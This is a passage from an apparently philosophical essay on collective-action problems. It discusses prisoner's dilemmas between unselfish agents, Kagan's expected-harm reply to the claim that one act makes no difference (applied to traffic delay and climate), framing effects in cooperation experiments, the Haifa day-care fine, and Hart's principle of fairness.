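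He also showed that some moral motives create dilemmas. Suppose Ann can give her own child a benefit of 2 or Ben's child a benefit of 3, and Ben can give his own child 2 or Ann's child 3. They cannot communicate. In each cell of the table, the first number is the benefit to Ann's child and the second is the benefit to Ben's.

| | Ben helps Ann's child | Ben helps his own |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann helps Ben's child** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
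| **Ann helps her own** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Like the two hospital directors, Ann and Ben face a prisoner's dilemma although neither is selfish. Most people believe parents should put their own children first, but if Ann and Ben both do, each child gets 2 instead of 3. Many of the councillors who block housing are in a similar position. Many people think a councillor owes protection to the residents who elected her, but when all ten councillors provide it, every district misses out on a gain of 7.

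Adams (1989), in an article on Parfit's book, defines a theory as directly collectively self-defeating when it is certain that, if everyone successfully follows it, they will achieve the aims it gives each of them worse than if no one had. The theory that each person should do what is best for himself is self-defeating in this way in any prisoner's dilemma. Parfit did not think that this refuted the theory, because it is meant for individuals, and each individual does better by following it than by ignoring it. He thought that the same failure did count against ordinary morality, because a morality is meant for everyone together. He proposed revising ordinary morality so that, in cases like Ann and Ben's, parents should do what would be best for all their children if everyone did it.

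In *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating*, Budolfson (2024) rejects the premise that no plausible morality can be directly collectively self-defeating. If he is right, a parent can act as she should and still help bring about a result that every parent regrets, and the remedy has to be something other than a better morality. Whether or not he is right, unselfishness does not guarantee a good outcome, so a bad outcome is poor evidence of selfishness.

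David Gauthier tried to derive morality from self-interest, using the idea of conditional cooperators, who cooperate only with other conditional cooperators. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he called the perfectly competitive market a "morally free zone" because no one there imposes costs on people who have not agreed to them. He argued that morality applies only where there are such costs, or externalities.

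Whether conditional cooperators do better than opportunists, who always defect, depends on how well people can tell who will cooperate. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and half of all people are conditional cooperators and half are opportunists. Two conditional cooperators recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*. An opportunist fools a conditional cooperator with probability *q*. In all other meetings both players defect and get 1. A conditional cooperator then averages 1 + *p* − *q*/2 and an opportunist averages 1 + 2*q*, so conditional cooperators do better when *p* is more than 2.5 times *q*. If only a tenth of people are conditional cooperators, *p* has to be more than 6.5 times *q*.

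Drivers at a lane closure cannot pass this test, because a driver who sees only the back of another car will mistake an opportunist for a cooperator at least as often as she recognises a fellow cooperator. Long-time colleagues may pass it, but their repeated dealings already give them a reason to cooperate.

### Sen's fool

In *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen (1977) objected to definitions of preference like the one behind Binmore's payoffs. Under such a definition, anyone whose choices are consistent appears to maximise her own utility, whether she is "a single-minded egoist or a raving altruist". Every consistent driver is then optimising, including the one who stopped to move the mattress, so saying that the others were only optimising cannot excuse them.

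In *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, Peter and Schmid (2005) list Sen's three motives as narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. A person who feels ill on learning that someone is being tortured, and tries to stop it, acts partly from sympathy, since stopping it will make her feel better. If the knowledge doesn't make her feel worse, but she tries to stop the torture because she thinks it is wrong, she acts from commitment. Some drivers in the earlier examples value a stranger's minute at a quarter of their own, which is a model of sympathy. A driver who refuses to jump a queue because it isn't her turn, however little the others would lose, acts from commitment to a rule.

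Binmore could put commitment into the payoffs too, but then they would no longer measure how well a person's life goes. The payoffs represent welfare in the claim that two defectors end up worse off, but they describe choices in the proof that both will defect. Welfare and choice differ for a player who feels committed to keeping her word even when it leaves her worse off. Sen thought that someone who used a single ranking for her interests, welfare, moral views and choices, and had no use for the distinctions between them, must be "a bit of a fool" (quoted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006).

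Sen argued that two players in a prisoner's dilemma would both fare better if each behaved as though the game were an assurance game. They can still want the payoff of 5, but they need a reason to act on a different ranking of outcomes from the one that describes their interests, and a moral code can supply it. In *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005), he goes further and says that people can reasonably follow rules that go beyond pursuing their own goals, even unselfish ones, because living in a society gives them reasons to consider other people's goals too.

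### One driver's share of the blame

A moral code that tells people not to cause harm is hard to apply to drivers who each cause almost none. Suppose a man takes a gas-guzzling SUV out for fun. Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, examined the moral principles that might oblige him to stay at home and concluded that none did. Climate change will happen whether or not he goes, and his drive alone would not cause it. Nobody can trace a flood or a heatwave to his exhaust.

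According to a lecturer's outline of *It's Not My Fault*, Sinnott-Armstrong denies that a particular wasteful drive breaks an obligation, but he accepts that it is morally better not to waste fuel, that people may be justified in condemning wasteful driving in general, and that someone who regularly drives wastefully should perhaps feel ashamed.

Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018), in *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, defended the verdict against several objections, including that the drive has negative expected value. In passages that Vance (2025) quotes, they compare the drive to plucking a hair from someone's head, which makes no difference to whether he is bald. They also argue that dangerous climate change is emergent, like the sliminess of oil, because no single molecule of oil causes part of the sliminess. Critics reply that the physics is different, because each molecule of greenhouse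 gas absorbs and re-emits heat regardless of the others.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, offers a general answer to arguments of this kind. In his example, a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he sells 25. Most customers have no effect on how many chickens suffer on a factory farm. But a customer who doesn't know how many others will buy that day has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering another order, which affects 25 chickens. The expected effect of buying one chicken is therefore one chicken's suffering. The crate size does not matter, because a larger crate reduces the chance and increases the effect in the same proportion.

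In some remaining cases, each act seems to make a real change that is too small for anyone to feel. Kagan adapts an example from Parfit in which a thousand people each control one switch on a torture machine, and each switch raises the current imperceptibly. He argues that this description contradicts itself. If we ask the victim after each switch whether he is in pain, he says no at the start and yes at the end, so his answer must change at one switch or more. Nobody knows whose switch will make that difference, so each person should take into account the risk that it will be theirs.

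Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies that one act's expected effect may be far from the average effect. Real supply chains have slack. If shops routinely throw away unsold chickens and farms plan months ahead, a single purchase may be much less likely to change an order than the size of the order would suggest, and a customer can often know that.

The dispute about the climate is hard to settle because nobody can observe the effect of one drive. On a congested road, we can calculate it. The lane closure lets through 1,500 vehicles an hour, or one every 2.4 seconds. Suppose the queue lasts for another hour after a particular driver gets through. If she had stayed at home, each of the 1,500 drivers behind her would have got through 2.4 seconds earlier, so her trip delays them by an hour in total. If the queue had lasted only ten more minutes, the total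 delay would have been ten minutes, and if there had been no queue, she would have delayed nobody.

Sinnott-Armstrong's defence does not cover her. The delay is not emergent, since it rises with each car, and anyone with a video of the road could list the people held up. He could still say that losing 2.4 seconds harms nobody, but Kagan's reasoning is a good answer to this. Suppose all 1,500 are going to catch trains that leave every ten minutes, and they reach the station at random moments. A delay of 2.4 seconds gives each a 1 in 250 chance of missing a train and waiting ten minutes for the next. On average, six will miss one and lose an hour in total.

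Budolfson's objection has some force here too. Travellers who allow five minutes to spare will hardly ever miss a train because of one car, although having to allow those five minutes is itself a loss caused by unreliable roads. Most drivers, however, are not catching a train and just arrive 2.4 seconds later. The estimate that Manhattan's toll mostly benefits people who save half a minute each also raises the question of whether such small amounts of time add up to something that matters.

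If a commuter gives up her car for good on a road that would fill up again after a widening, new drivers take her place, and she saves the remaining ones little or nothing. If she stays home for one morning, other drivers don't hear about the empty place and so don't fill it. The figure of an hour is therefore more reliable for a single trip than for a lifelong habit, although people usually excuse the single trip and criticise the habit.

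Causing an expected hour of delay does not make the trip wrong either. On Kagan's argument, an act is wrong only if its expected harm is greater than the good it does. A nurse driving to her ward may do good worth far more than that hour, but a man driving in rush hour because he likes his new car almost certainly does not. The same drive on an empty Sunday road delays no one, but it still affects the climate. Defenders of the expected-harm argument have estimated the climate damage from a 25-mile drive at about six hours of serious harm to one person.

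### What a name does to the players

Describing behaviour as a game may change how people behave. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had Stanford students play a prisoner's dilemma over several rounds. Dormitory advisers had picked out the students they thought most likely to cooperate and most likely to defect. The experimenters called the game the "Community Game" for half the players and the "Wall Street Game" for the rest, with the same rules and payoffs. In the first round, about two-thirds of the Community Game players cooperated, compared with about one-third of the Wall Street Game players. The advisers' opinions did not predict who would cooperate.

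A second experiment with Israeli pilots and their instructors had the same result. In both, the people who predicted the players' behaviour greatly underestimated the effect of the game's name. This counts against explaining a defection by the defector's character, since acquaintances who thought they knew the players' characters could not tell the cooperators from the defectors. But the experiments were small, and a dormitory adviser's judgement is a rough measure of character.

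Later experiments have looked for the reason. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012) found in Sweden that a community label raised cooperation, compared with a stock market label, when players chose at the same time, but not when one player moved first and the other could see the move. Bernold and colleagues (2023), in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects*, report that researchers have taken this to mean the name changes what players expect of each other, not what they want. They add that labels made no difference in experiments where one person simply divides a sum of money with another, so expectations hardly matter. On this reading, players under the Wall Street name were no greedier than the others, but they cooperated less because they expected to meet greedy people and did not want to be the only one cooperating.

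Telling people that everyone around them is rationally looking after their own interests could make them less cooperative, even if it is meant as an excuse. Economics students hear this often, and Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested them in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993), using a prisoner's dilemma for small sums of money. Economics majors at Cornell University defected 60 per cent of the time and other students 39 per cent. Defection became less common among the other students as they neared graduation, but not among the economics majors.

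The three researchers also asked students at the beginning and end of a term whether they would return a lost envelope containing $100, and whether they expected others to. Answers became more cynical in a microeconomics class taught by a specialist in game theory than in an astronomy class. The students were answering about imaginary money, and the comparison between majors could not show whether economics makes people less cooperative or attracts people who already are.

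Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996) left envelopes containing $10 in lecture rooms at another American university. People returned 56 per cent of those left in economics classes and 31 per cent of those left in other classes, though there were only 32 of each. Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier (2003) used records from the University of Zurich, which asks its students every term whether they want to give to two funds for students in need. Economics students gave less, but the difference was there from the start and did not grow as they studied, so it seems to come from who chooses the subject. Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2021) surveyed students before and after intermediate microeconomics at the University of Massachusetts and found no effect on their self-interest or on how selfish they thought others were. The fear that a course in economics makes people selfish has not held up well. The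 name of a game, which tells players what to expect from one another, appears to influence them more than months of lectures.

### The late parents of Haifa

Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) is a well-known warning against replacing a moral rule with a charge. They recorded how many parents came late to collect their children from ten private day-care centres in Haifa over 20 weeks. When a parent was late, a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then less than $3, for parents more than ten minutes late. Over the next few weeks, lateness at those centres rose to about twice its earlier level, and it stayed there after they dropped the fine in the seventeenth week. Lateness did not change at the other four, which had no fine.

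One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and now felt that they were buying her time. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that parents had not known how the centre would react if they were often late. Once they learned that the worst consequence was 10 shekels, they had less to fear, and they still knew this after the fine was dropped. Both explanations fit the numbers. The study is small, and the fine was tiny compared with the monthly fee of about 1,400 shekels, so the study does not show that a larger fine would have failed.

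The doubling of lateness was not necessarily bad. If 10 shekels had been enough to pay the teacher for staying, and she was happy to earn it, the centres would have been selling a service that parents wanted. But the fine was too small to deter parents, and it destroyed the restraint they had shown before. The charge for driving into Manhattan is meant to work as a price, and it had little goodwill to destroy because few people felt guilty about driving there at rush hour. A charge for jumping the queue at a lane closure would be riskier, because most drivers now refrain from doing it without any charge.

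### Which kinds of blame survive

Someone who breaks a fair convention can still be blamed, however small the damage. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that when people restrict their own freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to the same restraint from those who have benefited from it. This right does not depend on the total harm, so it can apply against a driver who merges late even if she adds nothing to the total delay. She is cheating if drivers there share a convention of merging early. On a German road, the driver who closes the gap is the one cheating. Where drivers are evenly split between the two conventions, neither side has much reason to blame the other.

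Robert Nozick objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people cannot create duties for others merely by benefiting them. If neighbours set up a public address system and each spends a day running it, someone who has enjoyed listening from his window does not have to give up a day when his turn comes. The objection is weaker for drivers, who choose to use the road, and for the fishermen of Alanya, who enter their names for the draw. A convention must also be fair to people outside it. Councillors who respect each other's vetoes are loyal to each other at the expense of tenants who have no say, and a councillor who broke that custom to approve a block of flats would deserve thanks.

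People can also deserve blame for opposing a rule that would help everyone, including themselves. Like the Japanese students, a driver can use Braess's link and still want it closed, but using it and voting to keep it is harder to defend. Kagan's reasoning applies to votes too, even though one vote seldom decides anything. Closing the link would save 4,000 drivers 15 minutes each, or 1,000 hours every morning. Even if a driver has only a 1 in 4,000 chance of deciding the ballot, her vote to close the link saves an expected 15 minutes of driving time a day for as long as it stays closed. Unlike avoiding the link by herself, voting does not lengthen her commute. Sinnott-Armstrong similarly thinks that governments have the duty to deal with climate change and that citizens should press them to act.

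This kind of blame applies only to someone who would gain from the rule and knows it. A commuter who pays $9 a day and saves six minutes may be worse off under the Manhattan charge and can reasonably oppose it. Someone who believes that new flats raise rents is mistaken, which is a different fault. The blame does apply to a councillor who votes against a citywide plan to keep her veto, knowing that the plan would leave her own district better off.
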